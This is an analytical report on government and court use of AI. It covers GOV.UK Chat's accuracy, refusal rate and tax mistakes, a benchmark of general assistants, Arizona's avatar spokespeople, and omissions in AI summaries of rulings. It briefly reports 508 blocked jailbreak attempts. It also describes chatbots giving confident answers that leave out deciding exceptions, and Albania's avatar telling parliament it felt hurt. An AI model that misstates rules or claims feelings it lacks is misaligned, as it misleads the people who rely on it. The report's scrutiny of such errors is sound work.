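GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. This rate affects how to interpret its 90% accuracy figure, because a chatbot can raise its accuracy by declining hard questions. If the 90% covers only the questions it answered, then out of every 100 questions within its scope, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

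The 12 who get no answer are usually better off than the 9, because they know to look elsewhere. The agency has still tried to reduce the number who get no answer, because some people in the web pilot phrased reasonable questions in ways the chatbot could not handle with confidence. The chatbot can now ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous.

An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. The newest models were more powerful but slower than earlier ones, and the agency chose accuracy over speed while keeping the delay within what users would accept. It invited 144 people to compare answers at four speeds, and satisfaction rose when it simulated faster answers. Streaming, which shows the start of an answer before the system has finished writing it, could shorten the wait. But it conflicts with the final screening of drafts, because the chatbot cannot withhold a bad sentence that the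 user has already read. The agency says it would have to redesign some of its safeguards to use streaming.

People also tried 508 times during the pilots to "jailbreak" the chatbot, or trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response. That is about one attempt for every 50 questions, and the agency reports that its safeguards stopped them all. If future attempts resembled these, 508 failures in a row would put the success rate below about 0.6%. But attackers learn, and the agency can count only the attempts it noticed. These figures also don't measure accuracy, since most people who get a wrong answer asked in good faith.

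### How many wrong answers is that?

The agency released the chatbot quietly to users of its app on 26 March 2026. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked it more than 15,000 questions, and its performance had stayed at the level of the latest pilot, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). A rough estimate of the inaccurate answers follows:

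15,000 questions × 0.88 = 13,200 answers

13,200 answers × 0.10 = 1,320 inaccurate answers

The estimate works out to nearly 190 inaccurate answers a week. It assumes that every question was within the chatbot's scope, which is surely too generous. In the app pilot, people asked 2,670 questions, and the agency reviewed the answers to 1,338 that were in scope. If no others were in scope, the estimate for the first seven weeks falls by half, to about 660. The estimate also assumes that the public asked about the same mix of topics as the pilot users did. Not everyone who got an inaccurate answer was misled, because some people follow the link and some answers lacked only a minor detail.

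*AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that officials think the chatbot could deal with up to half of them. If the chatbot took 50,000 questions a day at the same rates, it would give about 4,400 inaccurate answers a day. Whether the public would be worse informed depends on how often the people now answering those calls are wrong.

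The 90% also carries a sampling error, since a different batch of answers would have produced a slightly different score. For a random sample of n answers at 90% accuracy, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ n)

With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 88% and 92%. The agency's samples were similar in size. It scored 1,084 questions and answers in the web pilot and reviewed 1,338 in the app pilot, but it does not say which sample produced the 90%. With a 2-point margin, the 1,320 could be anywhere between about 1,050 and 1,600. With only 37 answers, the margin is about 10 points.

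The formula assumes that all answers are independent, but answers within one conversation are not. A chatbot that misunderstands the first question will probably get the follow-up wrong as well. Assessors in the web pilot reviewed 419 conversations. If the 1,084 answers came from these conversations, and each conversation was right or wrong as a whole, the margin of error would be nearly 3 points. A larger sample would not correct for graders who make the same mistake every time.

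### The tests on tax

The uncertainty about accuracy on individual topics is much larger than the sampling error. Since the release, people have asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. Average accuracy can be high even when accuracy on one topic is low. For example, if a third of all questions were about tax and only 80% of those answers were accurate, 95% accuracy on everything else would still give an overall score of 90%.

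The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, asked the GOV.UK chatbot a series of common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the exchanges.

The group first asked whether someone who had received £5,000 in bank interest needed to do a tax return. The chatbot correctly explained that people must register if their savings income is over £10,000, added that other factors might still require a return, and described how the tax authority otherwise collects the tax.

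LITRG then asked the chatbot whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot wrongly said no. Tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so giving away a house bought for £200,000 and now worth £300,000 produces a gain of £100,000 before any reliefs. Gifts to a husband or wife usually incur no capital gains tax. The chatbot may have applied the rule for spouses to a sister, though LITRG does not suggest a cause.

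In the third exchange, the group posed as a pensioner with a pension of £33,000 and asked whether they had to repay the heating payment. The chatbot's reply began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is true for someone with no other income. But the charge depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so a pensioner who also received £3,000 in rent would have to pay. Further down, the chatbot suggested checking the threshold and gave the right link. LITRG worries that people will stop at the first line. The agency saw some reason for this concern in the first pilot, when some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

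The chatbot also misled Dan Neidle, a tax expert, on capital gains tax and tax-free childcare, according to a report in The Times summarised in Horton (2026), *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*. *The model is not the service* (Bearing & Course Advisory, 2026) describes the childcare exchange in more detail. The question was what would happen to someone's eligibility if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that the person would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. In fact, parents lose the support when either expects an adjusted net income of over £100,000. A person on exactly £100,000 might still qualify, so the conclusion could be right, but someone who believed the explanation would not realise that another pound of income could end their eligibility. The consumer organisation Which? noticed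 a similar threshold case with income tax. When asked whether a person starts to pay tax on earning £12,570 a year, the chatbot says no, which is correct because tax applies only to income above that amount.

The pensioner's and the parent's questions both look complete, because each contains a figure and nothing in the wording suggests that another fact is missing. The chatbot can ask clarifying questions, which helps when the wording is ambiguous, but the pensioner and the parent asked clear questions that left out the deciding circumstance. An experienced adviser would know to ask, "Is that all your income?"

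These findings are consistent with the 90% figure. At that rate, anyone who asks ten unrelated questions has about a 65% chance of getting at least one inaccurate answer, so a persistent tester will almost certainly find some. LITRG says its tests suggested a lower accuracy than the government's, but it gives neither the number of questions nor a score, and it acknowledges that its samples were much smaller and covered only tax. Its examples are better evidence of the kinds of errors the chatbot made than of how often it made them. They show that it could make expensive mistakes on ordinary questions after two and a half years of development.

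Correcting them is also difficult. The developers say they cannot fix answers to particular questions, because the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages and every improvement has to work across all of them. So telling the agency about the sister's house will not necessarily lead it to correct that answer alone.

### How general AI models do on the same subjects

The agency also says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used AI assistants, but it does not publish the assistants' scores. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) measured the models behind several such assistants. The paper came mainly from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. Its test set, CitizenQuery-UK, contains 22,066 questions with expected answers.

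The researchers collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model write questions and answers from each page for several imagined people, who differed in age, education, income and part of the United Kingdom. They modelled the phrasing on real requests for advice, mostly from Reddit, because machine-written questions tend to be too tidy. Three people then checked a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs twice.

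Eleven models answered the questions from their general training, with no search of GOV.UK. The researchers first removed refusals. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then broke each remaining answer into single claims and checked every claim against the expected answer. Three quantities follow:

- precision, the share of the answer's claims that the expected answer supports
- recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, with a maximum of 1
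- the score, called F1@K, which is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer contains five facts, and a model makes eight claims, four of which have support. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.8 and its score is about 0.62. A score of 0.87 therefore does not mean that 87% of answers were right, and it is not comparable to the 90% for GOV.UK Chat, which was not among the models tested.

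These are the results for five of the eleven, when the models received no example answers to imitate:

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Refusals | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
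| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

"Extra claims" are claims beyond the number of facts in the expected answer. Most models answered 7,355 questions, but the ChatGPT models answered only 500 because of access limits.

For every model, the median is higher than the mean. The pattern is clearest for ChatGPT 5.2, whose typical answer was almost perfect but which gave enough very poor answers to lower its mean to 0.81. The Open Data Institute gives examples of poor answers. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Qwen3 32B's answer to a pregnant woman listed the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available to her in Scotland, where it is not offered. A person reading either answer would have had no reason to think it was worse than the others.

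The general models almost never declined to answer, while GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. Part of the difference between them therefore comes from a choice about when not to answer. The researchers want models to say more readily that they do not know.

The benchmark can fail to penalise answers that leave out exceptions, which is where official chatbots seem weakest. Its recall counts how many claims have support, but does not check which of the expected facts they cover. If the expected answer has four facts about a general rule and one about an exception, a model can split the general rule into five supported claims, leave out the exception and still score a perfect 1. The scoring may also be lenient in general. Claude 4.5 Haiku made on average nearly 17 more claims than the expected answers had facts, and the expected answers are only about 500 characters long.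 If each fact supported only one claim, most of the extra claims should have lowered its score, but it had the highest mean score. Either many of its claims repeated or subdivided the same facts, or the small grading model accepted claims it should have rejected. However, the researchers compared samples of the automatic grading with human judgement and found only minor differences.

When the institute gave the models three sample answers to imitate, six became less wordy, and five of those six scored lower. The institute attributes the drop to models not prioritising GOV.UK information when asked to be brief. But an answer with fewer claims is also less likely to reach full recall, so some of the drop may come from the scoring formula.

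### Two small tests of health answers

Official health chatbots have had less systematic testing. On 30 September 2026, a day after the White House launched America.gov, the CBS News medical correspondent Céline Gounder, a doctor and epidemiologist, published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026). Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found both right and wrong answers. A sample of 37 can expose serious errors but is too small to give a precise error rate. For example, if a chatbot got 33 of 37 questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 96%. That range assumes the questions were chosen at random, but a doctor testing a chatbot has good reason to pick contested ones.

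The test also uses a different standard of accuracy from Britain's. America.gov promises "simple answers only from official government sources", and its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines. Under a rule like the one for GOV.UK Chat, an answer that faithfully repeated a mistaken official page would count as accurate, even though a doctor who compared it with the medical evidence would mark it wrong.

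George Washington University's *New Study* (2025) tested the World Health Organization's chatbot, S.A.R.A.H., and two other chatbots on the 12 most common Google questions about quitting smoking. It compared their replies with an index based on American public health guidelines. Most of the replies across the three chatbots followed sound advice, but some contained errors or misinformation.

### Is the chatbot more accurate than a person?

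Before the wider launch, Ian Murray, then Britain's minister for digital government and data, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". Bearing & Course Advisory quotes the remark but gives no accuracy figure for humans.

The best support for Murray's claim comes from Canada, where tax helpline staff correctly answered only 17% of auditors' general questions about individual taxes. If British helplines were nearly as inaccurate, the claim would be true by a wide margin, even after counting the questions that GOV.UK Chat leaves unanswered. But the auditors tested one agency in another country on one type of question, and they used their own standard. British staff may do far better. They might also do worse than callers would expect under the strict British rule, which would fail an adviser, like the chatbot, for answering only two parts of a three-part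 question.

Bearing & Course Advisory objects to the comparison itself. Helpline staff can ask for a missing fact, look up the caller's record or pass a hard case to a specialist, while the chatbot's 90% measures only the text of its answers. The objection is strongest for questions like the pensioner's, where an adviser could ask about other income or see it on file. It is weaker for general questions, and the Canadian result is a reason not to assume that staff who could ask the right question will.

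Helpline staff make different mistakes from one another, so a caller who rings twice may get the right answer the second time. A chatbot's answers vary too, but an error in the material it retrieves can affect everyone who asks about the same rule. The operator can find such an error by reading the logs, though, which is much harder when the advice is spread over thousands of phone calls.

Murray may well be right about general questions and is probably wrong about many that depend on personal circumstances, but the published figures can't settle either point. The government could settle both with a direct trial, in which it put the same questions to the chatbot and to helpline staff and had experts grade the answers without knowing which came from which. About 700 questions to each would usually be enough to detect a difference between 90% and 85% accuracy. If British staff were as inaccurate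 as the Canadian ones, a couple of dozen would be enough.

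## Who approves the words of an AI spokesperson?

Officials settle an AI spokesperson's text before the avatar delivers it, whereas a chatbot's mistake reaches the user before any official sees it. The Arizona Supreme Court has announced its rulings through two avatars, Daniel and Victoria, since March 2025. The justices and their staff have described the procedure often enough for outsiders to trace a ruling through it. In the first case, a qualification was lost during that procedure.

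### Why the court wanted a spokesperson

In April 2024 the Arizona Supreme Court ruled that the state could enforce a Civil War-era law that banned nearly all abortions. Protesters gathered outside the state Capitol, and some people called for the removal of two justices. Ann Timmer, who became chief justice that summer, later conceded that the court probably deserved the backlash because it had not done enough to simplify the ruling for the public, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. She thought a news release and a video could have explained the legal basis of the ruling and what the court had not decided, such as whether the ban was constitutional.

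The justices had already tried opening each opinion with a short description of the decision, but Timmer told Arizona Attorney (2025) that this "wasn't doing it" for journalists and the public. In October 2024 the court began issuing news releases with its opinions. Timmer also wanted video and at first pictured a real person, but she told Phoenix New Times she thought that putting a justice on camera might be "kind of unseemly" and would take too long. Alberto Rodriguez, the court's communications director, suggested avatars from Creatify, a commercial program.

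### From opinion to script

At the Arizona Supreme Court, the justice who wrote the opinion drafts the news release, and the whole bench must approve its wording. That justice then works with the communications staff on a script for the avatar. The justices also approve the script, Timmer explained in Arizona PBS's *Arizona Supreme Court unveils AI avatars to announce rulings*. Rodriguez enters the approved script into Creatify, which produces the video.

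Officials have given conflicting accounts of who writes the first draft of the script. In May 2025 Timmer told NBC News that the justices wrote every word and that the court's AI "is not generative", according to LXC Politics' repost of the report, *Arizona Supreme Court turns to AI-generated 'reporters' to deliver news* (2025). Rodriguez told NBC that people write the scripts without generative AI, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Arizona court criticized for AI death penalty announcement*. But that summer Timmer described giving ChatGPT a court opinion, asking for a version at an eighth-grade reading level and making "a tweak or two" before sending it to the other justices.

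She may have meant only the avatar program when she spoke to NBC, since Creatify does not compose the words. Even so, "not generative" is a strange description, because Creatify generates a face and a voice. Or she may have started using ChatGPT after the interview, and other justices may still write their own scripts. But if ChatGPT drafted a script, the justices did not write every word of it.

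Approval is a weaker check when a justice edits a draft than when the justice writes the summary. A justice who writes has to decide which qualifications to keep, while one who edits has to notice which are missing, and a fluent draft doesn't help with that. Timmer's method also starts from the opinion instead of the release the bench has approved, so the script is a second summary that could differ from the first. About a year after the launch, the staff were basing scripts on the authoring justice's own summary, according to KGUN 9's *Arizona Supreme Court debuts artificial intelligence court news reporters*, a Tucson television report. The method may well vary between justices.

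The other justices see the draft before the public does, whoever writes it. They decided the case, so they would probably catch an invented holding, the error people tend to fear most from a language model, but they are less able to catch an omission.

### What the first release left out

The first video was about Roxanne Perez, who tripped over a case of bottled water that a Circle K shop had put on the floor at the end of an aisle. To win, Perez had to show that the shop owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused her injury. The lower courts ruled against her on the first point, reasoning that the shop had no duty to protect her from the water because it was "open and obvious".

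All seven justices disagreed. In *Perez v. Circle K*, Timmer (2025) wrote for the court that a shop has a duty to keep its premises reasonably safe for customers, however obvious the hazard. Whether the hazard was obvious or unreasonably dangerous matters at the second step, when a court asks if the shop breached that duty.

The news release from the Arizona Supreme Court (2025) explains most of this well, but it says that whether the hazard was obvious or unreasonably dangerous "should be determined by a jury". In the opinion, Timmer wrote that breach is *usually* a question for a jury, but that a judge can decide it when the evidence supports that result. The court of appeals had worried that shops would never again be able to end such cases early, and she called this concern "overstated". She also left open whether Circle K could still win without a trial, because the company had asked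 the lower court to rule only on duty.

A shop owner who read only the release could conclude that every such claim now goes to a jury, and might pay to settle one that a judge would have thrown out. The whole bench missed this omission. Arizona Capitol Times (2025) included the missing information, reporting that businesses could still have claims dismissed before a full trial.

Under the court's procedure, the release began with Timmer, who had just written two paragraphs on the point, so ignorance can't explain the omission. More likely, people who know an opinion well mentally fill in the missing qualification as they read. If so, having more justices approve releases would not help much. The court could instead give each draft to someone who has not read the opinion and ask them what a shop owner should now expect.

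The avatar's version shortened the ruling further. According to the Associated Press, Victoria said businesses must keep their stores reasonably safe "regardless" of whether a hazard is open and obvious. Taken alone, that could suggest that obviousness no longer matters, when it still matters in deciding whether a business breached its duty. Timmer had wanted the videos partly to explain what a ruling did not do, and the Perez release left out that kind of information.

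Journalists may pass such gaps on. Rodriguez has promoted the videos to them as a way to save time, telling KGUN 9 that the court has "really encapsulated it for you". A journalist who relied on the video alone in the Perez case would have missed what the Capitol Times reported.

### The smile and the job title

The Arizona Supreme Court's justices approve a text, and Creatify then adds a face, a voice and pacing. *State of Arizona v. Jasper Phillip Rushing* (2025), decided on 5 August, upheld the death sentence of a man who had murdered his cellmate. Daniel, the court's AI spokesperson, announced the ruling in a blue suit, with exaggerated blinks, and one viewer wrote "And it's smiling?" in response.

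Destiny Garcia of Death Penalty Alternatives for Arizona, a campaign group, called the video "bureaucratic and cold" and dehumanizing, and argued that if the court must make such videos, real people should deliver the news. The group's Instagram post asked readers to imagine their last hope "being denied by an algorithm in a suit". The justices decided the appeal, but viewers who see a synthetic man announce a death sentence can easily think an algorithm did, even if the script was approved.

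Timmer called the criticism "fair" and suggested that the court might add warnings or use older, more serious-looking avatars for such cases. She also defended the flat delivery, which the court uses for every ruling to be as neutral as possible, and said that showing emotion was not the court's place. That is a reasonable view, but a uniform delivery is not always neutral. The manner that suited a case about bottled water struck many people as callous in a case about an execution. The court had also decided in advance to make a video of every ruling, so its procedure had no step for considering whether this ruling should have one.

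The Arizona Supreme Court's launch statement called its two avatars "AI generated news reporters", according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *AI reporters unveiled for Arizona Supreme Court*. In *State Supreme Court Invents Fake AI Reporters To ‘Explain’ Its Rulings*, on the legal news site Above the Law, Joe Patrice acknowledged that the videos say at the start what the avatars are, but argued that viewers could still mistake a court's press release for independent analysis. A reporter might challenge the court's reasoning, and a human spokesperson could at least answer questions.

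Patrice is right that "reporter" is the wrong label. Rodriguez has said that the avatars are not meant to pass for real people, and the court attaches disclaimers. But those disclaimers only explain how the court made the videos, and "reporter" still misleads viewers about whose words they are hearing. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) describes a far more serious case of misattribution. In September 2026, an Arizona appeals court threw out a manslaughter sentence because the judge had relied on an AI video of the dead victim speaking words that his sister had imagined. Disclosing the use of AI did not cure the problem. Daniel and Victoria at least read words that the court has adopted as its own, so "court spokesperson" would be accurate.

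Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic wanted the disclaimer in the text description beside the video to be more prominent and harder to remove. If someone copied the clip to another site, the description would not go with it.

The court has kept the avatars, and Rodriguez plans to offer them in other languages. Translation would add another step where the meaning could change, and justices who don't read the language could not check the result themselves.

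### Summaries that nobody may cite

The Perez release ends with a disclaimer that readers may not cite it as legal authority or treat it as official commentary "by the Court or any member of the Court". This seems inconsistent with the approval procedure, in which every member agrees to the wording, and with Timmer's cheerful description of the videos as "our voice in better-looking people". The Arizona Supreme Court's *2026 Case Summaries* (2026), which staff write to explain cases that come up for oral argument, use similar language. The disclaimer fits better there because the justices have not yet decided the cases.

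Courts have published summaries without legal force for well over a century. Opinions of the US Supreme Court come with a syllabus, a summary by an official called the Reporter of Decisions, and a notice that the syllabus is not part of the opinion. The notice cites *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.*, a 1906 dispute over timberland in which the government relied on the headnote, or printed summary, of an earlier case. The court replied that a headnote is only the reporter's understanding of a decision, written for lawyers' convenience, and that this one misinterpreted the decision's scope. The government therefore could not rely on the headnote, even though it appeared in the court's official reports.

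That rule is easy to defend when the readers are lawyers, who can be expected to open the opinion, but it is harsher on the people Timmer wants to reach, who watch a short video because they will not read an opinion. A disclaimer at the foot of a release establishes which text prevails, but it does not help a viewer notice that the video left out an exception.

Until 2002, the Ohio Supreme Court's syllabus, a case summary approved by the judges, stated the law that the case established. This gave the judges a strong reason to include every condition, but it presumably also made the summaries harder for anyone else to read. Arizona's judges also approve their court's summaries, but those summaries have no legal force, so an omission has little consequence for the court.

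The UK Supreme Court issues press summaries with the same kind of notice as the one in *Dillon*. A justice also reads a summary of the judgment aloud in court, on camera. This is close to the arrangement that Timmer thought unseemly, but it has the advantage that nobody watching could mistake the speaker for a journalist or think that an algorithm had decided the case.

### Ukraine: a code that leads to the text

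A foreign ministry at war also has to worry that an enemy will forge its spokesperson. On 1 May 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an avatar called Victoria Shi to give statements on consular matters, such as help for citizens abroad. The ministry modelled the face and voice on the singer Rosalie Nombre, but stressed that only the avatar speaks for it. The ministry says its staff write and check the statements, and AI produces only the visual part. Dmytro Kuleba, then foreign minister, said the aim was to save diplomats' time.

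Each video carries a QR code that links to the written statement on the ministry's website. This works better than a disclaimer because viewers can compare the video with the text word by word. However, a forger can put a different code into a fake video and send viewers to a convincing copy of the site. It is safer to go to the ministry's site without using the code and treat the video as suspect if the statement isn't there.

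The code shows that the ministry really issued the words, which is most of what a viewer of a consular announcement needs to know. Such a code would help much less in Arizona, where the text behind the video is only a summary. Someone who traced Victoria's script to the Perez release could confirm that the court published it, but would still not know that a judge can sometimes decide such a case without a jury.

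### Albania: an avatar that speaks for itself

Albania's Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's public services portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister for public procurement. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so there is at least a named person to answer for it. A week later the avatar addressed parliament by video while opposition members protested.

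Speaking in the first person, the avatar told members that it had not come to replace people and that being called unconstitutional had hurt it. Officials presumably wrote or approved the text, but their approval could not make the claim of hurt true. The government was not hurt, and there is little reason to think the software was. Nickel argued that a person or organisation has to vouch for what a machine says, and here it is hard to say what anyone was vouching for. Arizona's scripts avoid this problem because Daniel and Victoria report what the court decided and express no feelings or opinions of their own.

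Diella responds to requests from the public on the portal and has also delivered a prepared speech in parliament, under the same name and face. Viewers cannot tell from the face whether an official has read the words first, which is what they most need to know.

### What approval costs

Approval gives an official the chance to stop any sentence before it reaches the public. Everyone hears the same words, so a journalist or lawyer can compare them with the authoritative text and object. Identifiable people have also agreed to the wording, so a forum can question seven justices about the Perez release, whereas nobody wrote the New York chatbot's sentence about tips.

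Approval mainly takes up the justices' time, which the avatars do not reduce. Rodriguez has said that producing a video once took up to six hours and now takes a few minutes, though the Associated Press put the new time at about 30 minutes. The justices still have to read a release and a script for every ruling, which they can manage because there are so few rulings. The court listed argument summaries for 24 cases in the first half of 2026.

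GOV.UK Chat received more than 15,000 questions in its first seven weeks. If an official spent five minutes checking each answer, the work would take 1,250 hours, or about five people working full time, which Britain could afford. Officials hope the chatbot might take over roughly 50,000 questions a day from call centres, and checking those answers would take more than 550 people every working day. Users would also wait far longer than the present 10.7 seconds, and many would give up.

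An institution could still approve some answers in advance. The rules that GOV.UK Chat got wrong, such as the tax on a house given to a relative or the income limit for childcare support, are few enough for a specialist to write and sign off the wording, including the exceptions. But a system can give a sound, approved answer to the wrong question, as Singapore's Ask Jamie did. Officials would therefore have to approve the text and test how the system matches answers to questions, and repeat both whenever the rule changed.

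## How much is lost when AI summarises an official decision?

Seven Arizona justices approved a news release that left out a judge's power to end a case without a jury. A language model can make similar omissions in thousands of summaries that nobody reads. The rate of loss varies with the model, the document and the strictness of the checker. Some of the most useful figures come from Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, which uses AI to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Its specialists rejected 9% of the summaries in a pilot. Once the tool was in daily use, 22% of the summaries they sampled failed the first check.

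### Four ways to get a ruling wrong

Suppose a housing court issues this ruling:

> A tenant who reports a broken boiler to the landlord in writing, including by text message, may withhold rent from the fifteenth day after the report, unless the tenant has refused the landlord access to repair it. The landlord argued that the right begins only on the thirtieth day, and Judge Moss agreed in dissent.

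An accurate one-sentence summary would be: "A tenant who reports a broken boiler in writing may withhold rent from the fifteenth day, unless the tenant has refused the landlord access." Each of the following summaries contains one error.

| Error | Faulty summary | Who could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped exception | "A tenant who reports a broken boiler in writing may withhold rent from the fifteenth day." | A tenant who turned the landlord's plumber away and now stops paying |
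| Rule too broad | "A tenant who reports a fault in writing may withhold rent from the fifteenth day, unless the tenant has refused the landlord access." | A tenant who stops paying because of a dripping tap |
| Rejected argument reported as the holding | "A tenant who reports a broken boiler in writing may withhold rent from the thirtieth day, unless the tenant has refused the landlord access." | A tenant without heating who pays for another fifteen days |
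| Invented detail | "A tenant who reports a broken boiler in writing may withhold rent and claim £200 from the fifteenth day, unless the tenant has refused the landlord access." | A tenant who deducts £200 that no court awarded |

The invented £200 is the easiest error to catch, because a search of the ruling for that figure finds nothing. The thirtieth day is harder to catch because it appears in the ruling, as the landlord's argument and the dissenting judge's view, but not as the holding, which is the rule the court decided on. Judgments contain many pages of arguments that the court goes on to reject. If software cuts a long judgment into pieces before summarising it, a piece may begin just after the words "the landlord argued", and the summary may then present the argument as the holding.

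Dropping the exception is an omission error. Every statement in that summary is true, so a reader who checks them against the ruling will find nothing to correct.

### Why counting shared words fails

Researchers have long graded summaries by how many words they share with a reference summary that an expert wrote. The best-known family of such scores is called ROUGE. Its simplest version works like this:

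score = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

The accurate 24-word sentence above can serve as the reference. This plain-language version is also correct: "If your boiler breaks and you tell your landlord by letter or text, you can hold back your rent after two weeks, unless you have refused to let them in."

| Summary | Words | Shared with the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
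| Dropped exception | 16 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Rule too broad | 23 | 22 | 0.94 |
| Rejected argument reported as the holding | 24 | 23 | 0.96 |
| Invented detail | 27 | 24 | 0.94 |
| Plain and correct | 30 | 6 | 0.22 |

The only correct summary gets by far the lowest score. The summary that reports the losing side's argument as law gets the highest, because it differs from the reference by a single word. Versions of the score that count pairs or longer runs of words have the same weakness. The scores are still useful for spotting summaries that are wildly off topic, but they are a poor guide to whether a summary is safe to act on.

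Automatic scores can also miss errors in summaries of real judgments. Heddaya and colleagues (2024) built CaseSumm, a dataset of about 25,600 US Supreme Court opinions and their official summaries, called syllabuses, and used it to test several models. Mistral 7B, a small open model, beat larger ones on most automatic scores. But legal experts who read the summaries preferred GPT-4's and found hallucinations in Mistral's, including wrong citations of earlier cases and misstated facts.

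*How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs for Legal Case Judgement* (2023), by its own account the first study of hallucination in legal summaries, tested models on Indian court judgments. The models that wrote new sentences scored slightly better than those that copied sentences from the judgment, but they often added inconsistent or invented information. *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement* (2024) used 7,130 judgments from India's Supreme Court and 793 from Britain's, each paired with a reference summary. It included a human evaluation and tested ways of reducing hallucination, one of which compares texts by meaning instead of by exact words. That method should help with the £200, but probably much less with the thirtieth day, because the ruling contains a sentence with almost the same meaning.

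### Checking claims in both directions

An expert compares the ruling with the summary and judges whether someone could safely act on the summary. This can catch all four errors, but it is slow and expensive, and experts disagree. Checking each claim separately, as CitizenQuery did to grade AI models' answers, makes the task more uniform.

The summary with the invented £200 makes four claims: that the right follows a written report of a broken boiler, that it begins on the fifteenth day, that the tenant may claim £200, and that a tenant who refused access loses the right. The ruling supports three of them, so the summary scores 75%. The summary that drops the exception makes only the first two claims, both of which the ruling supports, so it scores 100%.

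To find the missing exception, the checker also has to list what the ruling establishes and look for each item in the summary. The ruling has four main points (written notice, a broken boiler, the fifteenth day and the access exception), and the summary covers the first three. LawNet's automatic "fact score" could therefore miss a dropped exception if it only checks the summary's claims against the ruling.

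*Gavel* (2026) applies a checklist to summaries of much longer material. Earlier collections of court opinions mostly contained single documents of under 16,000 tokens, or roughly 12,000 English words. *Gavel* uses American civil rights cases, mainly ones filed in 2025 so that the models were less likely to have seen them in training. A checklist shows which kind of information a summary left out, which a single overall score hides. But a checklist usually gives each item equal weight, so the access exception counts as only one item in four, even though it is the only one that matters to a tenant who sent the plumber away.

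### Do readers understand more?

A summary that loses detail may still leave its readers better informed, since most people will never read the full decision. Ash, Kesari and colleagues tested this in *Translating Legalese* (2023), using 15 prominent US Supreme Court cases on abortion, affirmative action, labor, searches and LGBT rights.

GPT-4 first shortened the facts of each case to a sentence or two and summarised the court's syllabus in up to 2,000 words. It then rewrote the result in ten or fewer short paragraphs at a seventh-grade reading level (about age 12 or 13). The researchers used the syllabus because most opinions were longer than the roughly 6,000 words GPT-4 could then handle at once. The syllabus is itself a summary, so the text readers saw had been condensed three times. A legal professional read all the finished versions and judged them faithful to the opinions' arguments.

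In July 2023 the researchers recruited 120 people online, half of them without a college degree. Each person read about five cases, each in either the AI version or a summary that legal professionals had written for the website Justia. Readers of the AI version correctly identified which way the court had ruled about 80% of the time. The researchers reported this as an 11% improvement over Justia's readers, which implies a rate of roughly 70% for Justia. The question had two possible answers, so guesses would be right half the time. If everyone who didn't know guessed, readers knew the answer about 60% of the time with the AI version and 40% with Justia's.

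That is a substantial gain, but it may have little to do with AI. The Justia summaries were written at a level suited to university graduates, and a lawyer who wrote for 13-year-olds might have done just as well, though GPT-4 makes this kind of writing much cheaper to produce.

The test also would not have caught the errors that matter most here. Someone who read any of the four faulty boiler summaries could still say that the court had sided with tenants. Readers, especially those without a degree, found the AI versions clearer and were more willing to share them, but they can't notice that an exception is missing if they have never heard of it.

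The researchers acknowledge a trade-off between fidelity and simplicity, and one of their own examples shows it. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion, concerned a Mississippi law that banned abortions after 15 weeks, except in medical emergencies and cases of severe fetal abnormality. GPT-4's longer summary included these exceptions, but in the opening of the seventh-grade version, the law "banned most abortions after 15 weeks". This is accurate, but a pregnant woman in Mississippi could not learn from it whether the ban applied to her.

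Some information was already missing from the text GPT-4 summarised. Its simple version of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, left out the evidence on how segregation affected children psychologically because the syllabus had left it out. A checker who compared the summary only with the syllabus would have missed this omission.

Early prompts also sometimes led GPT-4 to add counterarguments or commentary, so the researchers told it to write from the majority's perspective and persuade the reader to agree. This reduces the risk of reporting a rejected argument as the holding, but it gives the reader an advocate's account of the decision. The researchers note that someone could use the same technique to slant a summary toward their own views. A court using such a prompt would be promoting its ruling while appearing only to explain it.

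### The Home Office pilot

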